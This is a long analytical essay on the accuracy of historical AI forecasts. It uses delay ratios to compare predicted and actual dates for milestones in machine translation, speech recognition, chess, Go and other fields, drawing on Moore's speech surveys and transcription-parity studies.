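Bar-Hillel was wrong that high-quality automatic translation was unattainable "altogether". Large language models can now work out that "pen" means a playpen in his example about a toy box, "The box was in the pen". This is weak evidence, because the example has appeared in textbooks for decades and a model may have learned the answer from them. The WMT results are better evidence, because the organisers use recent texts and ordinary writing is full of similar ambiguities. Bar-Hillel said he was comparing average machine output with the work of an average qualified translator, who also makes mistakes, and by that standard machines have caught up in some languages.

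He was right that translation requires knowledge of the world, and probably right that nobody could write all of it down. His mistake was not expecting a machine to learn it from text. A network that learns to predict words in billions of sentences makes fewer errors if it captures which things usually fit inside which others, even though nobody has given it a list of sizes. In 1960 he warned researchers against overestimating statistics, and in 1962 he called speculation about learning machines for translation premature at best.

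Yet in 1953, before Dostert's demonstration, he had written that accurate automatic translation would need storage for trillions of bits, programs that learned, or both. A language model with 200 billion adjustable numbers, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 3.2 trillion bits. Smaller models also translate well, so translation may not need that much storage, but it did need learning. In the 1960 survey he repeated that he did not believe machines could consistently translate well without sophisticated learning, and no machine has done so without it.

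His "altogether" included no date, so it has no delay ratio. For anyone deciding in 1960 whether to wait for automatic translation or build tools for human translators, his forecast was a much better guide than Dostert's, and it remained so for more than forty years.

One of his warnings has become more relevant as the systems have improved. He objected to programs that would produce smooth, complete translations with perhaps a 95% chance of being correct, because readers would have few clues to which sentences were wrong. He preferred output that showed its uncertainty, even if it was ugly. Developers of modern systems chose smoothness, and readers who don't know the original language usually can't tell when a fluent sentence is wrong.

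## Speech recognition surveys from 1997 to 2021

In 1997 the speech scientist Roger Moore asked researchers at a conference to predict when twelve statements about their field would come true, such as "More than 50% of new PCs have dictation on them". He repeated the survey at the same conference every six years until 2021. *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology* (Moore and Marxer, 2023) compares all five sets of answers. The 1997 group was more than three times too optimistic about dictation on PCs. It expected machines to match human transcribers in 2020, which was roughly right.

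Like the 1989 chess survey, Moore's surveys are better evidence than the famous forecasts of Simon, Dostert or Hut, which people still quote because they were bold or badly wrong. Moore fixed his wording before anyone knew the outcomes and accepted answers from anyone willing to respond. He also asked the same questions five times, so his results show how opinions changed.

The 1997 answers were so pessimistic that the researchers agreed not to publish them, because they feared the effect on funding agencies. Moore (2005) later released them with the second survey in *Results from a Survey of Attendees at ASRU 1997 and 2003*. Respondents could remain anonymous, and 78% of the 1997 group did. Experts' public forecasts may therefore be more optimistic than their private ones, which is another reason to be wary of quotations.

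### Dates that kept moving

The conference was a workshop on automatic speech recognition that leading researchers attended. Respondents wrote down the year in which they expected each statement to become true, or an X for "never". In 1997, 81 of the 180 people at the workshop responded. The overall median in the table covers all answers to the twelve statements and counts "never" as later than any year. The last column shows how far the medians moved, on average, from one survey to the next for the ten statements whose median was a year in every survey.

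| Survey | Respondents | Overall median | Years ahead | "Never" answers | Average move in medians |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1997 | 81 | 2010 | 13 | 17% | |
| 2003 | 105 | 2020 | 17 | 22% | 4.0 years later |
| 2009 | 127 | 2028 | 19 | 28% | 6.9 years later |
| 2015 | 61 | 2025 | 10 | 17% | 1.4 years later |
| 2021 | 21 | 2030 | 9 | 2% | 0.3 years earlier |

Moore and Marxer report that the dates predicted in 2003 were on average about six years later than those predicted in 1997, so the goals looked no closer after six years. If the 1997 group had judged the pace of progress correctly, later groups would have had no reason to change the dates.

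The size of this move depends on the kind of average. The overall median moved by ten years and the medians of individual statements by four. The overall mean hardly changed, from 2056 to 2055, but it is almost useless because a few people gave years such as 5001 and 10000. For automatic captions on television, the mean forecast moved from 2031 to 2018, which Moore described as greater optimism. But at least one person in 1997 had answered 3001, and without that one answer the 1997 mean would also have been about 2018. The median moved slightly the other way, from 2010 to 2012. (The published tables of medians list the 1997 forecast for captions as "+3" years. It should be +13.)

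Between 1997 and 2009, the individual medians shifted later by almost eleven years. Moore (2011), in *Progress and prospects for speech technology*, concluded that the future seemed "generally no nearer than it has been in the past". One respondent in 1997 had expected this, answering every statement with "in 10 years" and adding that this answer had been valid 25 years earlier and would stay valid for another 25. In 2021, a year before that period ended, the overall median was still nine years ahead.

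Moore suspected that people tend to predict that most hard problems will be solved a fixed number of years from when they are asked. Someone with this habit can have almost any delay ratio (R), depending on when they answer. Suppose an achievement comes in 2017 and a researcher always says "ten years". R is 2.0 for the answer given in 1997, 1.0 for 2007 and 0.2 for 2015, even though the researcher has learned nothing in that time.

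The predicted dates largely stopped receding after 2009. Moore and Marxer's earlier *Progress and Prospects for Spoken Language Technology*, which covers the first four surveys, suggests that the new confidence came from Apple's launch of its voice assistant Siri in 2011 and the growing success of neural networks. Between 2009 and 2021 the individual medians moved only about one year later in total, so the goals came roughly eleven years closer.

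In 2021, the share of "never" answers fell sharply, from 17% to 2%. In 2015, 58% of respondents thought there would never be "No more need for speech research", compared with 14% in 2021. However, the 2021 sample was very small, and the organisers had trouble getting anyone to respond. The 2% was about six answers out of 250. The fall is too large to be chance, but 62% of respondents gave their names, compared with 11% in 2015, and people willing to do so may have been more hopeful than their colleagues. The dates they predicted were hardly more optimistic than before, at nine years ahead instead of ten.

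### Capability and adoption

Moore's list mixed forecasts of capability (what machines will be able to do) with forecasts of adoption (what people will buy or use). Adoption also depends on prices, habits and alternatives. The ratios below count whole calendar years, as his tables do, because the respondents named only years.

The 1997 survey respondents expected most new PCs to have dictation in 2000. Microsoft included dictation in Windows Vista, which went on general sale in January 2007. Most new PCs ran Windows, so the statement was literally true by about 2008. The forecast wait was 3 years and the actual wait was about 11, so R is 3.7.

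Yet the 2009 group gave a median of 2015, as if this were still to come, and the 2021 group gave 2020. Using 2020 as the date would make R 7.7. The respondents may have been thinking of dictation that worked well, or that people actually used. At the 1997 meeting, many attendees were sure that dictation would reach most PCs but wondered how many owners would choose to use it.

Speech input on most telephone answering systems was expected in 2002. Researchers at the 1997 meeting thought it especially likely because companies wanted to cut costs and might not give callers a choice. Nobody seems to have counted such systems, so the best available arrival date is the 2021 group's median answer of 2021, which gives an R of 4.8. That date is weakly supported because it rests on the opinions of 21 people, and the three previous groups had all said the milestone was three to six years away.

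In the 1997 survey, the median date for voice recognition being "commonly available at home" was 2007. Amazon began selling its Echo smart speaker in November 2014, and several respondents to the 2015 survey mentioned it as a sign of progress. If the Echo's release counts as fulfilling the prediction, R is 1.7. The median in both the 2015 and 2021 surveys was 2022, which gives an R of 2.5. Moore and Marxer write that the 2021 respondents acknowledged this statement as a reality, though their median was still a year away.

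The statement about booking flights by voice over the telephone shows most clearly that adoption is a separate question from technical progress. The median for when this would be "the norm" was 2007 in the first survey and 2032 in the fourth, while the share answering "never" rose from 5% to 41%. Speech recognition improved greatly in those years, but respondents pointed out that websites were a more convenient way to book. Even a perfect recogniser would not have changed that. In 2021 only 5% answered "never", and the median was 2030. If the statement comes true, its R will be a poor measure of how fast speech recognition improved.

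The surveyed researchers were sometimes good judges of adoption. The inventor Ray Kurzweil had predicted that by 2009 people would create most text by speaking. When Moore added this statement to the survey in 2003, 47% of respondents said it would never happen, and in 2009 a majority said so. In 2015, one respondent remarked that many users are not skilled at speaking their thoughts in clear, precise sentences, which better software cannot fix.

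Respondents were worse at predicting their own choice of methods. In 2003, 47% said that most recognisers would never completely abandon n-grams, which predict the next word from counts of short word sequences. The median forecast for abandoning them was 2100. Microsoft's best system still used n-grams in 2017, but leading recognisers now rely on neural networks that produce text directly from sound. If most systems had given up n-grams by 2026, the actual wait was at most 0.24 times the median predicted wait (R ≤ 0.24).

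### Human parity in 2016 and 2017

The 1997 group gave a median of 2020 for the statement that recognition accuracy "equals that of the average (individual) human transcriber". Researchers usually measure accuracy by the word error rate,

WER = (S + D + I) / N

where S is the number of words the transcript gets wrong, D the number it leaves out, I the number it wrongly adds, and N the number of words the speaker said. A transcript with one wrong word and one missing word out of 40 has an error rate of 5%.

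The standard test for conversation used recorded American telephone calls, either from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, or from CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like, usually more casually. Researchers had long cited a human error rate of 4%, but the figure came only from a "personal communication". To measure human error itself, Microsoft added the recordings to its usual transcription company's weekly work without saying why. One person transcribed each recording and a second corrected it. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system made slightly fewer errors than these professionals on both sets.

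IBM suspected that the human error rates were too high and measured them again. Three experienced transcribers listened to each recording three or four times, spending 12 to 14 minutes on each minute of speech, and a fourth checked their work. The new rates, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017), were much lower, especially on CallHome.

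| Transcriber | Switchboard WER | CallHome WER |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals hired by Microsoft | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system, 2016 | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's three transcribers before checking, average | 5.7% | 7.9% |
| IBM's best transcriber after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system, March 2017 | 5.5% | 10.3% |

Saon and colleagues concluded that machines had not yet reached human parity on Switchboard, and that parity was a "distant dream" on CallHome. But they compared their system with their best transcriber, whose work someone else had corrected. Moore's statement concerns only the average individual. IBM's system had already met that standard on Switchboard, with an error rate of 5.5% against 5.7%, though not on CallHome.

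Microsoft matched even the stricter Switchboard figure in August 2017. Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) reported an error rate of 5.1% in *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*. They also observed that human accuracy depends on how much effort the transcribers make. R for the 1997 forecast is 0.8 if the 2016 result counts and 0.9 if only the 2017 result does.

Switchboard is an easier test for machines than it looks. Saon and colleagues pointed out that 36 of its 40 speakers also appear in the training recordings, some in as many as eight conversations. A system can learn how these people talk, which helps explain why IBM's system did so much worse on CallHome.

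### Why the 2021 group still said 2030

Five years after Microsoft's announcement, the median forecast for matching a human transcriber was 2030. The respondents must have known about the 2016 and 2017 results, so they evidently did not think transcribing telephone calls between strangers was enough. Moore's statement does not specify what kind of speech the machine must transcribe. According to Becker's Hospital Review, Microsoft's Xuedong Huang said in 2017 that the field still had to deal with noisy rooms, distant microphones, accents and languages with little training data.

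Some may also have doubted the error rate as a measure, since it treats every word alike. Mansfield, Ng and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription*, examined which words people and machines get wrong when their average error rates are equal. In a test on workplace recordings, Zhong and Bezzam (2026), in *Voice Code Bench joins the Open ASR Leaderboard*, found two models with error rates near 10%, but one preserved 87% of important details, such as phone numbers and file paths, and the other 79%.

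But 2030 may have meant little more than "in about ten years". It was the median for five of the twelve statements in the 2021 survey, including voice control in cars and automatic transcripts of court and parliamentary proceedings.

Tests from 2025 and 2026 partly support the 2021 group's caution. In *Too Good to Be True* (de Oliveira, Peer and Gerkmann, 2026), 20 people transcribed short English recordings, which they could replay. They got 95.1% of the words right in clean recordings and 85.6% in those with background noise, while the best recognisers got 98.1% and 95.0%. However, the listeners were not professional transcribers, and the speech was mostly clear sentences about unrelated subjects. Machines also fail in ways people do not. One recogniser, Whisper, sometimes got stuck repeating itself, and in the worst case made more than twenty errors for every word spoken.

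An earlier test had the opposite result. *Moravec's Paradox* (2025) reports that people understood about 80% of key words when the noise was as loud as the speech, while a recogniser got more than 80% wrong. When several people spoke at once, listeners could nearly always repeat the right person's sentence, but the machine mixed the voices together. The test is weaker evidence about noise because it used only nine listeners and one recogniser, and some of the human figures came from earlier studies. It is more convincing about overlapping voices, which the 2026 listening test did not cover. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026) found that dictation systems had error rates of 39% to 95% when several people were talking in the background.

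Professional transcribers may also still be better on ordinary broadcasts. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (2026) compared automatic transcripts of American religious radio with human ones. The machine's error rate was 5.1%, while two people transcribing the same clips differed on only 2.6% of the words. Knowledge of language helps machines less when the words are unpredictable. In *Conducting Mission-Critical Voice Experiments with Automated Speech Recognition and Crowdsourcing* (2025), people did better overall than a recogniser at picking out car licence plates from damaged radio recordings.

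In *GigaSpeechBench* (2026), leading commercial speech recognition services had error rates from 6% to 30% on English recordings, depending on the subject. These figures alone don't show whether machines have matched people, because people might also make many errors on the hardest recordings.

On the broadest reading, parity requires all the conditions that Huang listed. The statement had not come true in that sense by late 2026, so R for the 1997 forecast is at least 1.3. On the narrowest reading, R is about 0.8. Both are much closer to 1 than the ratios for dictation or telephone systems. Later groups did worse on the narrow reading. The 2009 group predicted 2035, which gives an R of 0.3 for the 2016 result. The 2015 group, surveyed only a year before Microsoft's announcement, predicted 2030, which gives 0.07.

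### Ten minutes on the telephone

The 1997 respondents expected it to take much longer before a person could talk to an automatic system by telephone for more than ten minutes "without realising it isn't human". Their median forecast was 2050, and 30% said it would never happen. The median stayed at 2050 in 2003 and 2009, then fell to 2035 and finally 2030.

Taken literally, the statement may have come true by 2017 without artificial intelligence. Lenny, a program that answers unwanted sales calls, plays a fixed set of recorded phrases in the voice of a rambling old man. *Using chatbots against voice spam* (Sahin, Relieu and Francillon, 2017) found that it could keep callers talking for tens of minutes, and that callers clearly recognised it as a machine in only 5% of the calls. According to Kaspersky, Sahin and Francillon later gave the average length as slightly over ten minutes, long enough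 for Lenny to go through all its phrases 1.7 times. If this counts, R is 0.4.

There are good reasons not to count it. The researchers used calls that people had put on YouTube, presumably because Lenny did well in them. The callers had a reason to put up with an odd conversation because they wanted to sell something, and those who didn't say Lenny was a machine may not have believed it was human. The British phone company O2 makes a similar claim for Daisy, an AI "granny" that can keep phone scammers talking for 40 minutes at a time, according to OPB's *A phone company developed an AI 'granny' to beat scammers* (2024). Daisy can respond to what the caller says, but scammers are also determined to keep the conversation going.

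A stricter version would require the machine to fool someone who is trying to tell whether it is human. Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) played recorded conversations of 20 to 60 seconds to 397 people and asked whether one of the speakers was human, in *Human or Machine?*. None of the nine AI systems passed. Listeners took them for human 7% to 31% of the time, compared with 87% for real people speaking English. The systems followed the conversation nearly as well as people, but their rhythm was too regular and they rarely hesitated or said "um".

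Newer systems are better. In October 2026 the company Tavus reported that 26 of 54 people had taken its AI for a human in a one-minute video call, up from 2.4% for its previous system (张, 2026, *首次通过“视频图灵测试”，新AI模型在视频对话中的表现几可乱真*). This was the company's own test, and one minute is much shorter than ten. Machines have already done better in text conversations, where judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time (Bradley, 2026, *Study Shows AI Can Pass The Turing Test More Reliably Than Humans*).

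The strict version is therefore still unresolved, but it will be late only if it arrives after 2050. If it arrives in 2030, as the 2021 group expected, R will be 0.6.

| Statement | 1997 median | Forecast wait (years) | Finish line | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictation on most new PCs | 2000 | 3 | Windows Vista, by about 2008 | 3.7 |
| Speech input on most telephone systems | 2002 | 5 | 2021 group's median, 2021 | 4.8 |
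| Voice recognition common at home | 2007 | 10 | Amazon Echo, 2014 | 1.7 |
| Accuracy of an average transcriber | 2020 | 23 | Microsoft on Switchboard, 2016 | 0.8 |
| Ten-minute telephone conversation | 2050 | 53 | Lenny, by 2017 | 0.4 |

The same researchers, answering on the same day, were too optimistic about the three nearest goals and too cautious about the two most distant ones. The near goals were mainly about products reaching offices and homes, while the distant ones were about what a machine could do, so the table doesn't show whether the optimism came from the short forecasts or from slow adoption. The stricter criteria for meeting a goal would also weaken the pattern, because they raise the ratio for human parity above 1 and leave the telephone conversation without a ratio.

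## Do mastered problems take three to four times longer than forecast?

Most of the scored forecasts from before 1970 took two to four times longer to come true than predicted. Later forecasts show no such pattern, with half coming true early and half late. The table lists 28 forecasts from the earlier cases, each paired with the achievement that best fits its wording.

The comparison excludes a few forecasts that give only a limit on the delay ratio (R), such as Kasparov's prediction of "No way" before 2000, and others known only from recollections after the event. It also excludes the later stakes in the 1968 chess bet and the repeat rounds of the speech survey, because they would count the same question several times.

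| Forecast | Made | Forecast wait (years) | Finish line | Actual wait (years) | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dostert, translation in limited fields | January 1954 | 5 | Systran at the US Air Force, 1970 | 16.5 | 3.3 |
| Simon and Newell, chess champion | November 1957 | 10 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 39.5 | 3.95 |
| Simon and Newell, new theorem | November 1957 | 10 | Robbins conjecture, 1996 | 38.9 | 3.9 |
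| Averbakh, chess at grandmaster level | 1963 | about 35 | Deep Thought beats Larsen, 1988 | about 25 | 0.7 |
| Bellman, checkers | February 1965 | 10 | Solution, 2007 | 42.2 | 4.2 |
| McCarthy and Michie, beating Levy | August 1968 | 10 | Deep Thought, 1989 | 21.3 | 2.1 |
| McCracken, beating Levy | 1979 | 5 | Deep Thought, 1989 | about 11 | 2.2 |
| Levy, trend in chess ratings | 1986 | 8 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 10.9 | 1.4 |
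| Berliner, chess | January 1989 | 3 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 8.3 | 2.8 |
| Edmonton survey median, chess | May 1989 | about 11 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 7.9 | 0.7 |
| Adams, chess | by February 1990 | 4 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 7.3 | 1.8 |
| Deep Thought's designers, chess | October 1990 | 1.7 | Deep Blue, 1997 | 6.6 | 3.8 |
| Marsland, chess | 1991 | 25 | Deep Blue, 1997 | about 6 | 0.2 |
| Larsen, chess | 1993 | 20 | Deep Blue, 1997 | about 4 | 0.2 |
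| Hyatt, chess | March 1993 | 17 or more | Deep Blue, 1997 | 4.2 | 0.2 |
| Speech survey, dictation on new PCs | 1997 | 3 | Windows Vista, by 2008 | 11 | 3.7 |
| Speech survey, telephone systems | 1997 | 5 | 2021 group's median | 24 | 4.8 |
| Speech survey, voice recognition at home | 1997 | 10 | Amazon Echo, 2014 | 17 | 1.7 |
| Speech survey, average transcriber | 1997 | 23 | Microsoft, 2016 | 19 | 0.8 |
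| Hut, Go | July 1997 | 100 | AlphaGo beats Lee, 2016 | 18.6 | 0.2 |
| Cook, Go at 1 dan | 1997 | about 13 | Zen beats Tromp, 2012 | about 14 | 1.1 |
| Schaeffer's team, checkers | 2005 | 1 | Solution, 2007 | nearly 2 | 1.9 |
| Hsu, Go | October 2007 | 10 | AlphaGo beats Lee, 2016 | 8.4 | 0.8 |
| Yamashita, Go | 2011 | 4 | AlphaGo beats Lee, 2016 | about 5 | 1.2 |
| Player in a Go forum | 2011 | about 10 | AlphaGo beats Lee, 2016 | about 5 | 0.5 |
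| Coulom, Go | March 2014 | about 10 | AlphaGo beats Lee, 2016 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| Hypermind, about 50% on MATH | August 2021 | 3.9 | Minerva, 2022 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Metaculus, Riemann hypothesis | July 2026 | about 13.5 | Proof, November 2026 | 0.3 | 0.03 |

The median R is 3.6 for the six forecasts from before 1970 and about 1.0 for the 22 later ones. Only five of the 28 ratios lie between 3 and 4, and three of those are from before 1970.

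Six forecasts is a very small sample, and two of them have disputed finish lines. If we use the most generous finish lines for Dostert's forecast (1.9) and the theorem forecast (0.9), the early median falls to 2.0. If we use METEO's weather translations (4.7) and the Riemann proof (6.9) instead, it rises to 4.1. The median early forecast was late either way, but the figure of "three to four" depends on a few choices about what counts as success.

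### Averaging ratios

An ordinary average of ratios is misleading because it gives more weight to late achievements than to early ones. Suppose one achievement takes four times as long as forecast and another takes a quarter as long. The forecasters were wrong by the same factor in opposite directions, but the average of 4 and 0.25 is about 2.1, which suggests that achievements usually come later than forecast.

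On a logarithmic scale, 4 and 0.25 are equally far from 1. Averaging the logarithms and converting back gives the geometric mean,

G = (R₁ × R₂ × … × Rₙ)^(1/n)

which is 1 in this example. For the 22 later forecasts, the ordinary average is 1.4 and the geometric mean is 0.8, so the choice of average decides whether the group looks late or early. The median is almost the same on either scale, and one extreme value such as the Riemann forecast hardly affects it.

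On the logarithmic scale, the median error, ignoring direction, was a factor of 3.6 for forecasts made before 1970 and 2.5 for later ones. Later forecasters were somewhat more accurate, but the main change was that they overestimated as well as underestimated how long problems would take.

### Four biases

A forecast counts as resolved only once its goal is reached, so the table leaves out the longest delays. If five ten-year forecasts made in 1960 were about goals that take 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 years, the true median R would be 4. But by 2026 people would have reached only the first three goals, and the median R for those is 2.

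Some real forecasts are in this position. In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would set off "an explosive development in science" in 1978. If that has not happened, R is already at least 4.0. On a strict reading, the 1957 music forecast is also unresolved, with an R of at least 6.9. A median can include both because it depends only on their rank, not their exact values. Adding them raises the early median from 3.6 to 3.9.

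Fame also distorts the sample. If 20 of 100 forecasts are wrong by a factor of four, 80 are about right, and writers quote each bad one ten times as often as each good one, about 71% of the quotations will be of bad forecasts. Some famous errors may not be genuine. In 1970 *Life* magazine quoted the AI researcher Marvin Minsky as expecting a machine with average human intelligence "in from three to eight years". That quotation gives an R of at least 7.0, but Minsky denied having said it.

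*Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015), by the AI forecasting research group AI Impacts, suggests two reasons why published dates for human-level AI are too early. Forecasts of earlier dates are more likely to be published, which the group thought shifts the median by less than a decade. Optimists are also more likely to join the field, which it thought could shift the median by around two decades. Both figures are rough guesses, and human-level AI has no agreed arrival date.

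Fame seems to matter less among the later forecasts. The seven from surveys, contests and forecasting sites have a median R of 0.8, and the 15 by individuals or small teams have a median of 1.1. We cannot make this comparison for forecasts before 1970, because all six are by individuals or pairs.

Recent forecasts have another problem: they have not had time to be very late. If someone made a forecast in year t with a forecast wait of h years, then by 2026

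R ≤ (2026 − t) / h

For a ten-year forecast, the limit is 6.9 if it dates from 1957, 4.0 if it dates from 1986 and 1.0 if it dates from 2016. Every ten-year forecast since 2016 that has already come true must therefore look on time or early. Only eight of the 22 later forecasts in the table could have reached an R of 4 by now, and their median is 2.5. But their forecast waits were short, from one to eight years, so a delay of a few years was enough to produce a high R. 2.5 probably overstates how late later forecasts usually are, and 1.0 probably understates it.

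Scoring every question at its deadline avoids this problem because it also counts goals that nobody has reached. The Forecasting Research Institute did this for its 2022 tournament on threats to humanity. By mid-2025 it knew the outcomes of 38 of the 172 questions, including some about technologies that had not arrived.

The last bias comes from counting many forecasts of the same event. R falls as the event approaches unless forecasters shorten their predicted waits at the same pace, which the speech researcher who always says "ten years" does not do. A forecaster in May 1989 would have had to say "within two years" to match the ratio for Simon and Newell's chess forecast.

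Half of the 28 forecasts are about either Deep Blue's victory or AlphaGo's defeat of Lee Sedol. If each achievement counts once, represented by the median ratio of its later forecasts, the median for the later period is 1.1. This is still far below the early median, so repeated forecasts of the same event explain little of the difference between the two periods.

### Multiplying by four

Multiplying forecast waits by four would help if AI achievements usually took four times as long as forecast, but it makes at least two forecasts less accurate. In the Edmonton chess survey of 1989, the median wait of about 11 years becomes 44, which moves the date from 2000 to 2033. Deep Blue won in 1997, so the error grows from three years too late to 36. Coulom's ten-year Go forecast of 2014 moves from 2024 to 2054, and its error grows from eight years too late to 38.

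Multiplying a forecast wait by four divides its R by four, which brings R closer to 1 on a logarithmic scale only if R was above 2. The correction therefore improves five of the six forecasts made before 1970, although McCarthy and Michie's improves only slightly. It improves only five of the 22 later forecasts.

A 2016 survey of machine learning researchers provides a better test, because its scoring included tasks that machines had not yet managed. The researchers estimated how many years it would take for each of 32 narrow tasks to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”*, judged that machines could do ten of the tasks after five and a half years, compared with about nine implied by the median answers.

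He then calculated a Brier score, the average of

(p − o)²

where p is the probability that the experts gave to a task and o is 1 if machines could do it by the scoring date and 0 if they could not. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The experts scored 0.19. Levermore also worked out what they would have scored with longer or shorter waits:

| Change to every forecast wait | Brier score |
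|---|---|
| 1.5 times shorter | 0.26 or 0.27 |
| 1.2 times shorter | 0.21 |
| None | 0.19 |
| 1.2 times longer | 0.25 |
| 1.5 times longer | 0.26 or 0.27 |

His summary and main text differ on which of the two larger changes scored 0.26 and which scored 0.27. He did not try a factor of four, but if it pushed every task down to 10%, the lowest probability his method allowed, the score would be 0.26, slightly worse than forecasting 50% every time.

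Levermore's judgements were partly subjective, and he rounded probabilities down to the nearest figure the experts had given instead of estimating the full distribution. The test also covers only the first few years after the survey. Still, if tasks generally took three or four times longer than forecast, far fewer than nine should have been done.

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) draws the opposite conclusion from recent history, that forecasts "consistently underestimate near-term progress". Its main evidence is the 2021 forecasts about the MATH and MMLU tests. A rule based on those tests would also fail in some fields, since Levermore found that AI had progressed faster than the experts expected in writing and coding, but more slowly in game playing and robotics.

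### How optimistic the early field was

In his review of early AI forecasts for Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973 but that later writers often exaggerate it. One of his examples is Simon's 1960 statement that within twenty years machines would be capable "of doing any work that a man can do". Simon was forecasting what machines could technically do, and in the same passage he expected people to keep an economic advantage in some manual work, some kinds of problem-solving and jobs that involve dealing with people face to face.

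Some respected researchers also disagreed with the optimists. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy and Minsky tried to persuade John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that computers would soon do much more. When Minsky offered to bet that an existing IBM computer could be programmed to read printed letters faster than a person, Pierce replied, "These are nice bets, but how long do we have to wait?" Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, thought that translation and pattern recognition might require a different kind of computer.

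Neither man gave a date, so neither is in the table. Muehlhauser notes that most early AI publications made no prediction about the pace of progress, and that sceptics may have had less reason to write one down. The early median of 3.6 therefore covers only people who named dates, and they were probably more optimistic than their colleagues.

A 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists supports this. Of those polled, 27% expected computers with adult human intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% later than that. The median answer was between 1992 and 2022. If such computers have still not arrived, the R for that answer is at least 1.1 if the median was 2022 and at least 2.7 if it was 1992.

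### The 1973 survey of future products

*Forecasting and assessing the impact of artificial intelligence on society* (Firschein, Fischler and colleagues, 1973) described a survey of 41 AI experts about possible products. The survey used the Delphi method, in which participants answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. All the experts considered the same list of products, so nobody picked out the boldest answers afterwards.

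*Intelligent machines are on the way* (1974) gives the expected dates of the first prototypes. Most of these dates are hard to score because "prototype" is a loose standard. For example, the experts expected industrial robots with hand–eye coordination by about 1980, but General Motors had already demonstrated a system that used a camera to line up a wheel with its bolts. The article also gives dates for automatic diagnosticians and for robot tutors that would teach nearly as well as a person, but it sets no measurable standard for either.

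Two descriptions are specific enough to check. The first is a "talking typewriter" that would transcribe speech at normal speed with as few errors as a human typist. The experts expected a prototype by the mid-1980s. If Microsoft's 2016 result on telephone calls counts, the forecast wait was about 12 years and the actual wait was 43, so R is 3.6. The second is a "universal game player", expected by about 1980, that would learn new games from instruction and play games, including Go, at up to master level. Even if 5 dan counts as master level, no program reached that rank until about 2012, so R is at least 5.5.

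These two results suggest that early forecasts tended to be too optimistic, not just the ones that became famous. But the survey's answers were not especially careful. Each expert spent about five hours on all three rounds, and Firschein and colleagues admitted that some who disliked the method answered half-heartedly. Adding both ratios to the 22 later forecasts raises that group's median only from about 1.0 to 1.1.

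The researchers also warned of a tendency to "overestimate near-future possibilities and to underestimate longer term prospects". The 28 forecasts in the combined table fit this description well:

| Forecast wait | Forecasts | Median R |
|---|---|---|
| 5 years or less | 10 | 2.5 |
| 8 to 11 years | 10 | 1.5 |
| 13 years or more | 8 | 0.2 |

Part of this pattern comes from how the delay ratio is calculated. It divides by the forecast wait, so long forecasts would tend to have low ratios even if people chose their dates at random. Recent forecasts add to the effect because they have had less time to run late. A 25-year forecast from 1991, for example, could not yet have a ratio above 1.4. The pattern is therefore weak evidence about psychology, but it still means that correcting a long forecast by multiplying it by four is especially risky.

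### Forecasts about other technologies

In one review, forecasts about computers did better than those about other technologies. Albright (2002) examined 100 innovations that a 1967 book had forecast for the rest of the century. Eight experts graded each forecast, with separate grades for those that were wrong and those that might still come true (Open Philanthropy, 2017). Fewer than half of the 100 forecasts were good and timely, but in computers and communication about 80% were. Albright attributed the difference to the steady rise in computing power and fall in its cost in 1967, which gave forecasters a trend to extend.

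This scoring would miss some of the largest errors in the combined table. An innovation counted as timely if it arrived before the end of the century, whether in 1970 or 1999. The 80% figure shows that most of the forecast computing innovations arrived by then, but not that the forecasts' timing was accurate.

Results in other reviews also vary by field and by study. In 1976, George Wise sorted old forecasts into 18 areas of technology and found that the share that proved right ranged from 18% for housing to 78% in the best area, according to O'Reilly's *Learning from Past Forecasts and Assessments*. *Should we trust the oracle?* (1977) went back to the contributors to a 1969 Delphi study, who found their own forecasts over-optimistic. But RAND's *How Accurate Were Predictions for the Future?* (2020) reports that many predictions from its 1964 study of 82 experts came true. RAND was assessing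 its own work, and "many" is too vague to compare with Wise's percentages.

None of these reviews supports a fixed multiplier. They mostly count correct forecasts, which doesn't show how late the others were.

### Why the early forecasts were late

Hardware is the best explanation for chess and checkers, because the computers of 1967 and 1975 were far too slow for the methods that eventually worked. But it doesn't explain why forecasters failed to notice that the goals were out of reach. In 1957 there was no well-known trend to extend, since Moore's law, the steady growth in the number of components on a chip, dates from 1965. By 1986, Levy could plot almost two decades of chess ratings, and his R was 1.4.

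In machine translation and speech recognition, more of the delay came from using the wrong method. Researchers spent decades on rules and then on word statistics before switching to neural networks. In 1961, Shannon suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need machines whose parts had no simple, separate functions, a description that fits neural networks fairly well. He also expected such a machine to be very difficult to invent.

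However, a wrong assumption about how a problem will be solved can make a forecast too late as well as too early. Hut and Hyatt looked at the weaknesses of existing Go and chess programs, assumed that people would have to fix them one by one, and predicted dates that were much too late. Such assumptions can therefore explain why forecasts miss by large factors, but not why most of the early ones missed in the same direction.

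Idle years added to the delay most clearly in checkers, where people worked on the solution for only about 14 of the 42 years. In machine translation, the funding cuts came too late to explain why researchers missed Dostert's deadline. For AI as a whole, historians disagree about how idle the period was. Muehlhauser cites accounts that date the first "AI winter" from funding cuts around 1973, while the AI researcher Nils Nilsson called the decade from about 1975 "boomtimes". Where work did stop, the early forecasts may have been part of the cause, since missed deadlines gave funders a reason to lose interest.

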